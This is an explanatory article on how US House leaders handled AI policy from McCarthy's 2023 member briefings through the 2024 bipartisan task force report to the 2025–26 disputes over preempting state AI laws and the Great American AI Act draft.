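# US House Leaders and AI: McCarthy's Briefings, the 2024 Task Force, and Johnson and Jeffries on Regulation

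## What House leaders control, and McCarthy's AI briefings of 2023

The House of Representatives is the larger chamber of the United States Congress, with 435 voting members elected every two years. Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular concern of its leaders in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Kevin McCarthy, the California Republican who was then Speaker, first arranged lessons on AI for members. His successor, Mike Johnson of Louisiana, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries of New York, created a bipartisan AI task force in February 2024. By 2026 Johnson and Jeffries disagreed openly about whether Congress should pass binding AI rules.

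### Leaders and committees

The Speaker of the House presides over the chamber and leads the majority party. *Party Leaders in the House* (2017), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists the Speaker's main powers as referring bills to committees, deciding who may speak or make a motion, and appointing members to select committees. The majority leader, the party's second-ranking leader, works closely with the Speaker to schedule bills for the floor. In practice, a bill that the Speaker opposes rarely reaches a vote. The Speaker has the tightest control over "suspension of the rules", a fast procedure for passing bills. Only a member whom the Speaker recognises can move to use it, which gives the Speaker "virtually complete control" of the process, according to the service's *The Speaker of the House* (2017).

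A minority leader has much less power. He speaks for the smaller party, plans its tactics and chairs the panel that assigns its members to committees. He can bargain with the Speaker and publicise a position, but he cannot schedule a vote.

McCarthy won the speakership on 7 January 2023, on the fifteenth ballot (Wikipedia, *Kevin McCarthy*). No speaker election had needed a second ballot since 1923. The House removed him on 3 October, and two days later Axios described the fight to replace him in *McCarthy allies quietly undercut Scalise's speaker bid* (2023). Johnson won the post on 25 October. He told Axios that nothing could have prepared him for the "whirlwind" of taking over mid-Congress (*GOP leadership looks to help Mike Johnson settle in as House speaker*, 2023). Jeffries has led the House Democrats since January 2023, always in the minority. Since his party's victory in November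 2026, he has been Speaker-designate, the incoming majority's choice for Speaker before the full House votes in January. Johnson is the outgoing Speaker.

House leaders seldom write bills themselves. They leave that to the committees of jurisdiction, the standing committees with authority to write and amend bills on a given subject. House rules define those subjects broadly, so they overlap. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* gives the example of roads, where one committee handles construction, another the annual spending, a third the taxes that pay for it, and a fourth vehicle safety. When a bill falls under several committees' jurisdictions, the Speaker sends it to all of them and names one as primary. Each may act only on the provisions within its jurisdiction, and the House usually defers to a committee's judgment on whether to report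 a bill.

AI falls under more committees than roads do. In April 2026 two members introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which went to seven committees: Science, Energy and Commerce, Agriculture, Oversight, Education and Workforce, Judiciary, and Ways and Means. A Speaker who wants a broad AI law therefore needs several committee chairs to understand the subject and agree, which helps explain why McCarthy started by holding briefings for members.

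### From MIT to the hackathon

The AI lessons began before McCarthy was Speaker. In April 2023 he told Fox News (2023) that he had taken "a number of members" to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) more than a year earlier. Goba (2023), in Semafor's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress*, placed the trip in 2022 and called it a crash course in AI. Neither outlet named the members who went.

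McCarthy also told Fox News that MIT had a course on AI and quantum computing for generals, and that he had asked the university to develop a version for the House Intelligence Committee "and others". He did not name the course. A likely candidate is the three-day programme for senior officers described in MIT's *Educating National Security Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, although that description does not mention quantum computing. The first half of the programme, which is held on campus, covers the basics of AI, machine learning and data, along with weaknesses such as adversaries deliberately manipulating AI systems. The second half covers how a commander might use the technology. Aleksander Madry, one of the programme's two faculty directors, soon began teaching members of the House.

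He did so on 25 April 2023, at a session that House leadership opened to all members of both parties. Madry and his MIT colleague Antonio Torralba explained how AI works, in what members described to Goba as an "AI 101 course". Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said he came away with "a good description of the complexities of AI processing". The press reported little else about the content, and neither Fox News nor Semafor gave an attendance figure. McCarthy told attendees that the purpose was to "gather information together before we go into the legislative process".

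The best-documented session came three weeks later, on 15 May, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attended a closed dinner at the Capitol. McCarthy had spoken to him about addressing members. The hosts were Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, and Mike Johnson, then a junior member of the Republican leadership. About 60 House members attended, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). Altman answered questions and demonstrated ChatGPT for two and a half hours. He had it write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, then a speech for Johnson introducing the bill. One person in the room told KTVZ that members were "riveted". Newsio (2023) reported that McCarthy went to a separate event with Altman the next day.

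In a statement before the dinner, Johnson described AI as both an unprecedented threat to humanity and an extraordinary opportunity, according to NBC News' *House members to host bipartisan dinner with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He also spoke of urgent calls for Congress to act before it was too late.

Altman was an odd choice of teacher because he was also lobbying for a new federal AI agency, licences for the technology and safety standards. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times that his proposals on licensing and testing could favour established companies like his own. "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder," she said. The MIT professors had no company to promote that evening in April, but they drew far less coverage.

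In September, ten members of the House Intelligence Committee, seven Republicans and three Democrats, went to MIT. They met the deans of engineering and computing and other faculty to discuss AI and quantum computing in relation to national security, according to the committee. This may be the tailored course McCarthy had described in April, but the committee did not mention him in its announcement. It described the visit as part of its own outreach to universities, which had already included Stanford and the University of Mississippi.

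On 14 September McCarthy and Jeffries co-hosted the last event, the fifth Congressional Hackathon, a five-hour public meeting about improving Congress's own technology. According to the organisers' report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Congressional Hackathon 5.0 Report* (2024), hundreds of people from the congressional community took part; FedScoop, a trade publication, reported dozens. Speakers treated AI mainly as an office tool. Dylan Irlbeck, a fellow with the Senate Finance Committee, proposed that language models draft the official summaries of bills, with human analysts approving each one. A discussion group imagined an "AI Member Voice", which would draw on a member's votes, memos and emails to answer constituents and to preserve an office's knowledge when a new member took the seat. Some participants worried about misinformation, but most saw opportunities, according to Roll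 Call's *As lawmakers eye regulation, AI could reshape Congress itself* (2023).

Nineteen days before he lost the speakership, McCarthy called himself "a constant optimist" and said he understood the fear of AI. He also described a pilot project to use AI to position firefighting helicopters before lightning storms.

### The case for learning first

McCarthy never set out his reasoning as a formal argument. Put in order, his remarks to Fox News and at the briefings come to this:

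1. Most members know too little about AI to legislate on it.
2. The subject crosses committee lines, so training one committee will not solve the problem.
3. People who write law on a subject they do not understand are likely to write bad law.
4. Therefore Congress should teach all its members before it drafts anything.

Members of both parties accepted the first premise. In a statement for *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse* (Goba, 2023), Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, blamed "technological illiteracy" for much of Congress's delay. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said he spent a surprising amount of time persuading colleagues that armies of evil robots were not the main risk. Lieu planned a bill for an expert commission on regulation, to follow "once we feel smart enough to know what we're talking about". The second premise follows from the House's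 rules on referral.

McCarthy gave little support for the third beyond a joke about Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer of New York. He said that Schumer used a flip phone, and that a man who could not work a smartphone should perhaps not be talking about AI. Madry gave a better illustration when he testified to a House panel that March. He warned against regulating AI as if it were human, for instance by asking a system to explain its reasoning and then trusting the answer. A legislator with no training could easily write that mistake into law.

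Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow without a further assumption, that waiting does less harm than acting on partial knowledge. McCarthy did not argue for that assumption or say how anyone would know when members had learned enough. Without such a test, "educate first" can justify a delay of any length. Goba noted that Congress had still not regulated social media almost twenty years after Facebook's launch, and ignorance was not the only reason.

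Schumer had proposed to move faster. On 13 April 2023, twelve days before the MIT session, he announced a framework for AI law, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *AI … Is Here To Stay* (2023). Companies would have to let independent experts test their AI systems before each public release or update, and let users see the results. Schumer set four "guardrails" around that requirement. Three, labelled "Who", "Where" and "How", were to inform users and give the government the data it needed to regulate. The fourth, "Protect", was to align AI systems with American values, according to Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy dismissed this approach as "political".

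McCarthy's and Schumer's approaches overlapped. Schumer's framework was an outline, and he was still consulting experts on it. On 13 June he opened the first AI briefing for all senators, taught by Torralba, who had taught the House seven weeks earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech on the Senate floor that day, Schumer (2023) said elected representatives could not "afford to be in the dark about how AI works". McCarthy could have said the same. But Schumer meant to learn and draft at the same time, with comprehensive legislation as his declared goal, while McCarthy put off drafting and named no goal beyond learning. Fortune (2023) observed in June that House efforts to regulate AI were more scattershot than the Senate's and that House Republican leaders had set out nothing ambitious.

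Schumer's method did not produce a comprehensive law either. In 2024 he and three colleagues published the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, which they meant to complement the committees' work. The comparison shows that leaders could brief members and prepare legislation at the same time, but not that McCarthy's caution prevented a law.

Madry's testimony matters more for McCarthy's position, because Madry was one of his instructors. He testified on 8 March 2023 before a subcommittee on technology and government innovation (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). The chair, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, read an opening statement that ChatGPT had written. Madry told the panel that only a few companies could afford to build the large general systems, and that other firms were building specialised products on top of them, such as tools for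 choosing whom to hire. He said a flaw in a general system would pass into every product built on it, and when something went wrong it would be hard to say who was liable.

He concluded that government must not "abdicate" the future of AI to the big technology companies. As a first step towards regulation, it should ask them what their algorithms were for and whether anyone could explain the results. MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress* reported that he would be "extremely worried" if it did not. Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech* reported that he compared AI companies to "social media on steroids" and urged Congress not to let them regulate themselves.

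Madry agreed with McCarthy that inquiry comes before rules, but he wanted officials to question the companies about particular systems. At a briefing, an expert explains a technology to legislators, so a member could attend all of McCarthy's sessions and still not know what any company was doing with its models. House committees already have the authority to question companies through hearings and investigations.

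McCarthy did not rule out regulation. After losing the speakership, he told Axios that he saw AI as "a positive" but that government could not stay on the sidelines (*McCarthy eyes AI for new career, can imagine working with Musk*, 2023). He left Congress at the end of 2023, and Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that he launched a technology institute in November 2024. He did not name a rule he would support in any of these remarks.

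### What came of the briefings

The confirmed results of the briefings are modest. Members of both parties attended, and about 60 House members, roughly one in seven, watched Altman's demonstration. Nobody published a measure of what they learned, and no AI statute traces back to the briefings.

The hackathon produced a written list of proposals with no formal force, including the AI-drafted bill summaries. A month later the Library of Congress was experimenting with such summaries, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Flash Report* (2023), a monthly series on AI in the legislative branch. The hackathon was not necessarily the reason, since the Library had worked with machine learning for more than ten years and the committee had requested its first progress reports before the event. By December more than 200 staff members from over 120 offices had contributed to an advisory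 group on how the House should use AI. The committee does not attribute any of this to McCarthy's briefings.

Supporters of the briefings could point instead to Johnson and Lieu, who hosted the Altman dinner and were both central to the task force nine months later. Johnson, as Speaker, created it with Jeffries, and Lieu co-chaired it with Obernolte (Speaker of the House, 2024). But Lieu and Obernolte had been teaching their colleagues about AI since before the first MIT session, and they might well have led such a group without it.

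## The 2024 task force and its case for step-by-step regulation

By early 2024 members of Congress had held a year of forums on AI and introduced many bills, but the effort had stalled, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). In January a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the Democratic primary. On 20 February Johnson and Jeffries announced the Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. A task force is a temporary group of members whom the leaders name to study a subject and recommend action, but it cannot advance bills.

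### The mandate and the members

Johnson and Jeffries both wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI, but they differed slightly on regulation. In the announcement from the Office of the Speaker of the House (2024), Johnson wrote that Congress should "carefully consider what guardrails may be needed". Jeffries wrote that "certain guardrails must be put in place to protect the American people", and that ordinary Americans should share the benefits equitably. The task force's mandate followed Johnson's milder wording. Members were to explore how Congress could keep the country ahead "while considering guardrails that may be appropriate". They were also to write a comprehensive report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals, in consultation with the committees of jurisdiction.

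Johnson and Jeffries each appointed twelve members, ranging from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive from New York, to Michael Cloud, a Texan in the conservative House Freedom Caucus. Several knew the subject well. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was a graduate student in machine learning, according to FedScoop's *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force*. The leaders drew the members from the committees that would have to write any AI law, so that they could take the recommendations back to those committees. One of them, French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, became chair of the Financial Services Committee in January 2025.

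Johnson chose Obernolte as chair. Obernolte holds a master's degree in artificial intelligence from the University of California, Los Angeles, and founded a video-game studio before entering politics. Lieu, the co-chair, studied computer science at Stanford before becoming a lawyer. In January 2023 he had introduced a House resolution on AI that ChatGPT wrote. In the announcement, Lieu called himself a "recovering Computer Science major" and predicted that dealing with AI would not be "an easy or quick or one-time task".

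Over the next ten months the members held hearings and roundtables and consulted more than 100 experts from business, government and universities. Some also gathered evidence on their own. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) reports that Ami Bera, a California Democrat and physician, asked healthcare organisations for information.

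The task force adopted its recommendations unanimously, as NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* reported. Unanimous support gave the recommendations a chance of surviving a change of majority, but it also limited the report to what Ocasio-Cortez and Cloud could both accept. This is probably why the members recommended a study or left the matter to the courts on some of the most disputed questions.

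### What the report recommended

The task force published its report on 17 December 2024, as Republicans prepared to take full control of Congress and the White House, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024). Johnson's emphasis had shifted since February, when he wrote that AI could transform "our economy and our society". His December statement, which appeared in Campus Technology's *Congressional Task Force Releases Recommendations for AI Governance* (2025), replaced "society" with "national security".

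The report is more than 250 pages long. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) quotes its tally of 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. Kudrin and colleagues and the law firm Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* give the same numbers of findings and chapters but count 85 recommendations. Neither explains the difference.

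Seven principles run through the chapters:

- Establish whether an AI problem is actually new.
- Promote innovation.
- Protect people against AI's risks and harms.
- Empower the government to use AI itself.
- Keep regulation with the agencies for each sector.
- Legislate incrementally.
- Keep humans at the centre of AI policy.

The first test is whether a problem is new, because much of the rest depends on the answer. Discrimination by a lender is an old offence even when the lender uses AI, so Congress may only need to check that existing law still works. The members wrote that other problems are "truly new", because no earlier technology could do what AI now does, and those may need new law.

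Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024) identified the sectoral and incremental principles as the report's two defining ones. Under sectoral regulation, the agency that already regulates a field also regulates AI in that field. The Food and Drug Administration would oversee medical AI, for example, and bank regulators would oversee AI in lending. The alternative is a single AI regulator with authority across all fields, such as the licensing agency Altman had lobbied for in 2023. The Biden robocall shows how the sectoral approach can work. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission, which has regulated telephone calls for decades, declared robocalls with AI-generated voices illegal under a 1991 law, so Congress did not have to act.

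An incremental approach means passing narrow laws one after another as understanding grows. The alternative is a single comprehensive AI law, which Schumer set as his goal in 2023 and the European Union adopted in 2024. Incremental lawmaking often goes together with relying on existing agencies, but neither requires the other. Congress could have existing agencies enforce a comprehensive law, or it could create a new AI regulator through a narrow one.

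### From findings to recommendations

The chapter on government use is the simplest example of the method. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had surveyed 23 agencies, and 20 reported using AI. Yet the members found no "single source of comprehensive guidance" on how agencies should use it responsibly. They therefore recommended that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, set the policies, with technical help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

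The members also wanted agencies to disclose what AI they use, how they developed it and what data went into it. If an agency could not release the data because of privacy, security or a company's secrets, it would describe how it had collected the data. The members found that agencies lacked AI experts, so they recommended new ways of hiring them and more training for existing staff.

The task force was taking small steps, building on an existing law whose principle both parties had accepted. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, pointed out that Congress passed a law in 2020 requiring OMB to issue binding guidance on the government's own use of AI. OMB had done so.

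Civil rights were harder, because there the recommendations had to reach private companies. The members traced much AI bias to "unrepresentative data, skewed data, and incomplete data". If a company trains a hiring tool on the records of a mostly male workforce, for instance, the tool may learn to rank women lower. Kudrin and colleagues list five recommendations that followed:

- Developers should keep people involved in significant decisions.
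- Agencies should understand how AI produces discriminatory outcomes and guard against them.
- Sectoral regulators should have the money and knowledge to deal with AI in their fields.
- AI systems should be transparent to the people they affect.
- Developers should create standards to reduce bias.

The recommendation about regulators matters most, because an agency cannot enforce a discrimination law against a hiring tool that its staff do not know how to examine. But none of the five recommendations, as Kudrin and colleagues summarise them, would give a rejected applicant a new right or require a company to test its tool before using it. Willmary Escoto of the digital-rights group Access Now welcomed the chapter's direction and asked for such a testing requirement, an "algorithmic impact assessment" before deployment.

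Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, wrote that AI systems can also develop arbitrary preferences that match no historical pattern of discrimination, and that the resulting unfairness may go "undetected and uncorrected". If she is right, better data will not be enough, and an agency that waits for complaints will miss unfairness that nobody has noticed.

The task force's work on content authenticity covered synthetic images, audio and video. Its members listed dangers including fraud, political interference, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and weighed them against the constitutional protection of free speech. They found no single solution and recommended both technical tools and public education. They also urged legislators to concentrate on demonstrable rather than speculative harms. NOTUS reported a more ambitious proposal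 for a national system to verify identity online. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the task force, argued that it would also prevent identity theft. He put fraud against the government's COVID programmes at $60 billion to $120 billion, much of it identity fraud.

Several chapters are more cautious. The data privacy chapter makes only two brief recommendations, to widen access to data in ways that protect privacy and to pursue privacy laws that apply to every technology. The members recommended a study of federal preemption of state AI laws. They avoided recommending copyright legislation because so many cases were still before the courts, but they suggested clarifying how existing law applies. Competition policy appears only in an appendix of subjects for future exploration.

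### Catastrophic risk from frontier models

None of the 15 chapters is about catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or its developer might lose control of it. The national security chapter is mainly about military rivalry. In it, the members warned that adversaries were already using AI for military purposes and that China had overtaken the United States in AI patent applications and journal publications. They recommended closer congressional oversight of AI in national security and more AI training at the Defense Department.

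The chapter on open and closed systems discusses publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer's permission. The members acknowledged that publishing them helps research but could also help criminals and hostile states. They did not conclude that the government should restrict open-weight models, but they left room for it to do so later.

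People with opposite views of catastrophic risk liked the task force's report. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, praised the task force for rejecting "AI doom" scenarios. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for strong safety rules, commended its support for standards, evaluations and research. Both could approve because the task force supported better testing methods without requiring any company to use them. It did not recommend licences or compulsory pre-release tests for frontier models.

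### The argument for narrow laws

The case for incrementalism depends on four claims, though its supporters seldom state the last:

1. AI changes too quickly for Congress to foresee all the rules it will need.
2. Existing laws and agencies already cover many AI harms, so Congress mainly has to fill gaps.
3. Congress can correct a mistake in a narrow law more easily than one in a comprehensive law.
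4. The harm that occurs before Congress fills a gap will be limited or reversible.

Hardly anyone disputed that AI changes quickly. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, accepted that no single law could deal with every unforeseen consequence, but concluded that Congress should set minimum national protections first and revise them continually. Rapid change is also a problem for step-by-step legislation, since a bill addressing this year's harm may take effect after companies have moved on to a different product.

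The claim about existing agencies had the most support. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) said the findings closely matched the Chamber's call for a sector-specific approach. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that sectoral regulators would make oversight precise and avoid duplicating existing law. Chilson added that AI's many uses were a reason to regulate it by sector, since the same model may be harmless in one field and dangerous in another.

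Regulation by sector works well for a diagnostic tool or a credit score, but less well for the general-purpose model underneath, which belongs to no sector until somebody builds a product on it. If the model has a flaw of the kind Madry had warned about, each agency in a purely sectoral system would find it separately, and none would be responsible for overseeing the company that introduced it. Fazlullah similarly complained that the task force's "patchwork approach" would produce inconsistent law and uneven enforcement.

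Small steps are easy to correct only if little becomes hard to change while Congress waits. Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty, saw the copyright chapter as a counterexample, arguing that by the time the courts ruled, an industry built on other people's work would have established itself. The task force had noted AI companies' view that protecting copyrighted material in training data could be very hard at scale. Radsch replied that calculating the calories in packaged food had not been easy either, but the government requires it.

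Fazlullah objected mainly to the assumption that early harm will be limited. She called the approach "ex-post", meaning that regulators act after the damage, and judged it "insufficient to address AI safety concerns". She cited social media, where Congress waited two decades and, in her view, the harm to users is now plain. Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress, a former White House science adviser, made the same comparison, although she viewed the report more favorably and called it a roadmap for the next Congress. McCarthy, in arguing for learning first, had also not examined the harm that waiting could cause.

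How much this matters depends on the harm. If a bank's AI wrongly refuses a loan, a regulator can order compensation and Congress can tighten the law, but neither could undo an epidemic. The case for step-by-step regulation is therefore more convincing for the ordinary harms that fill most of the report than for catastrophic ones, which the report hardly covers.

Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, objected that the caution was one-sided. She wrote that the task force favoured rapid adoption of AI even where its benefits were unproven, and that Congress had passed a defence bill the same week to speed up the military's use of it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wanted comprehensive legislation to follow immediately and cited the AI Civil Rights Act, which it had endorsed.

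The chairs had spoken to the press three days before Iyer and Hendrix published these criticisms, so they were not replying to them. Obernolte told reporters that he and his colleagues had been "very vocal in the belief that something needs to be done". He called the report "the beginning", and said it would be effective only if future Congresses acted on some of it. Lieu had likewise said at the outset that one round of work would not be enough. These remarks are a fair answer to anyone who took the report for a finished policy, but they do not address Fazlullah's objection, because neither man explained why waiting for the next law would be safe.

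Passing one law at a time also poses a practical difficulty, because legislators have to decide which comes first. Vahid Behzadan, a computer scientist at the University of New Haven, praised the report in Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* but asked for clearer priorities among its many recommendations.

### What became of the recommendations

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is the later law that most clearly matches the report. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including images made with AI, without their consent, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 under suspension of the rules, the fast procedure that the Speaker controls.

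The Act fits the content authenticity chapter closely. It addresses a harm that the members had named and that victims could demonstrate, and it puts a duty on the companies that distribute the images. But it leaves out much of the chapter, including the proposal for verifying identity online. The report could not have prompted the bill, because senators introduced it in June 2024 and the Senate had passed it two weeks before the task force published.

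The CREATE AI Act matches the task force's recommendations more loosely. It would establish a national research resource to give university researchers and others the computing power and data that only large companies can now afford. The task force had recommended continued federal support for AI research and an open research ecosystem, and the bill is one way to provide both. Obernolte and Beyer introduced it in March 2025, but they had backed an earlier version in July 2023, seven months before the task force existed.

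In both cases the task force endorsed an idea that already had sponsors. The endorsements may have helped, since a unanimous bipartisan report makes it somewhat safer politically for members of either party to support a bill. But they are weak evidence that the report changed what Congress did.

The sectoral recommendations depended more on agencies' willingness to use their existing powers than on new laws, so the change of president mattered. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order directing agencies to manage AI's risks. In February 2025, Kudrin and colleagues doubted that the report would shape legislation under an administration committed to light regulation.

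Bera had hoped the task force would continue or become a "more formal select subcommittee". Obernolte said at the report's release that the task force's future was unclear. It ended with the report, according to Kudrin and colleagues, and Johnson and Jeffries did not reappoint it in the new Congress. Jeffries later set up a Democrats-only commission on AI.

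## Federal law over state law: the dispute about preemption

Congress passed few AI laws while state legislatures passed many, and the task force had to consider whether federal law should preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. Its members said Congress could use preemption for several purposes but warned that it raised complicated legal and policy questions. They recommended a study of the existing federal and state rules affecting AI.

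Under full preemption, Congress displaces every state law on a subject, usually in favour of a federal standard. A moratorium on state AI laws, which is different from a moratorium on developing AI, bars states from enforcing specified kinds of AI laws for a fixed period, and Congress need not replace them. With a federal floor, Congress sets a national minimum and lets states impose stricter rules. Congress can also combine these approaches, for instance by displacing a few kinds of state law for a few years and enacting federal rules on the same matters.

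### The ten-year moratorium

Five months after the task force recommended a study, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending package, the "big, beautiful bill". It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). Before the floor vote, Republicans reworded the clause to cover laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce and exempted laws with criminal penalties, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported. The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. Jeffries voted against it and fought it mainly over its cuts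 to Medicaid and food aid.

Some of the strongest resistance came from Republicans. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia told a hearing that she had voted for the bill without knowing about the clause, MeriTalk reported. The bill passed by one vote, so her opposition would have defeated it. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee has posted, a group of Republican governors asked Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune to remove the clause. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also objected, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025). They wrote that Americans needed immediate protection because the federal government had not acted.

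Johnson refused to remove the moratorium from the bill. On 4 June he said that Congress had to be careful not to have "50 different states" over-regulating a technology with "national security implications", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Johnson Says Hotly Contested Provision Will Stay Tucked Away*. He was particularly worried that Democratic-run states would stifle AI. Caldwell (2025) reported in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that Greene called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and promised to vote against the bill if it came back with the clause.

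She never had to, because senators voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, after a compromise that would have shortened it to five years failed. The House passed the final bill without it on 3 July, leaving state AI laws in place (Kohler, 2025, *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*). Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the moratorium, attributed the result partly to how drafters had shaped the measure to fit the Senate's rules for budget bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, soon promised to bring it back.

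### The defence bill and the executive order

Johnson's leadership team tried again in November. Majority Leader Steve Scalise and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. They wanted to head off new rules in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). In a post quoted in Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

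Many House Democrats objected before Jeffries took a clear position. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any such language, and a letter from the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) asked the leaders of both chambers to keep it out. When reporters asked Jeffries about the proposal on 1 December, he said it "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet", S&P Global (2025) reported. The next day Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said Republicans were looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

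Trump then acted without Congress. He had held back an executive order in November after Republican congressional leaders asked for more time to legislate, according to NOTUS. He signed the order on 11 December, writing that until a national standard existed, his administration had to "check the most onerous and excessive laws emerging from the States", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

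A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump relied on lawsuits against states and cuts to their federal funding. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called this unlawful and appealed to Johnson to act (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan*, 2025). Lieu likewise said the order "cannot preempt state authority" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REP LIEU Statement on Trump's Executive Order Restricting State Regulation of AI*, 2025). After Jeffries spoke at a press conference, The Pavlovic Today concluded from his position that legal challenges looked inevitable.

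By March 2026 Johnson was asking for federal rules as well as limits on the states. When the White House published a legislative framework on March 20, he joined Scalise and three committee chairs in promising to work "across the aisle to enact a national framework". Their statement, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026), mentioned protecting consumers and children as well as beating China. They had a practical reason to seek Democratic votes, because most bills outside the budget process need 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans had 53.

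### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte, who had chaired the task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first bipartisan text, the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them. The text was a discussion draft, released for comment before formal introduction. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, had persuaded her.

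The draft bill would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on fraud, and laws about how people use AI after its release. The sponsors defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting its training objectives, training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

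Trahan's office named several laws that the draft would displace, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, the state's law on watermarking AI content. The office said Congress would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the draft does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

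In exchange, Congress would impose national duties on frontier developers. The heaviest would fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out:

- They would have to publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risk and protecting their model weights.
- With each new frontier model, they would publish a report on its intended uses, risks and safeguards. Smaller frontier developers would have to do this too.
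- They would report a critical safety incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury.
- They would hire a federally licensed auditor to check their compliance and judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The audits would start within a year of enactment and recur every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock, who studies AI law, found that a company that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the auditor's criticisms.

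### How the leaders and their allies responded

On 3 June Johnson told reporters that he was "very optimistic" about the coming framework, which he said would protect people without stifling innovation (Bloomberg Law, *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday*, 2026). On 9 June, after the draft had appeared, Whitford's *US House AI proposal draws tepid congressional response* (2026) reported that House leaders had not embraced it. Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation instead.

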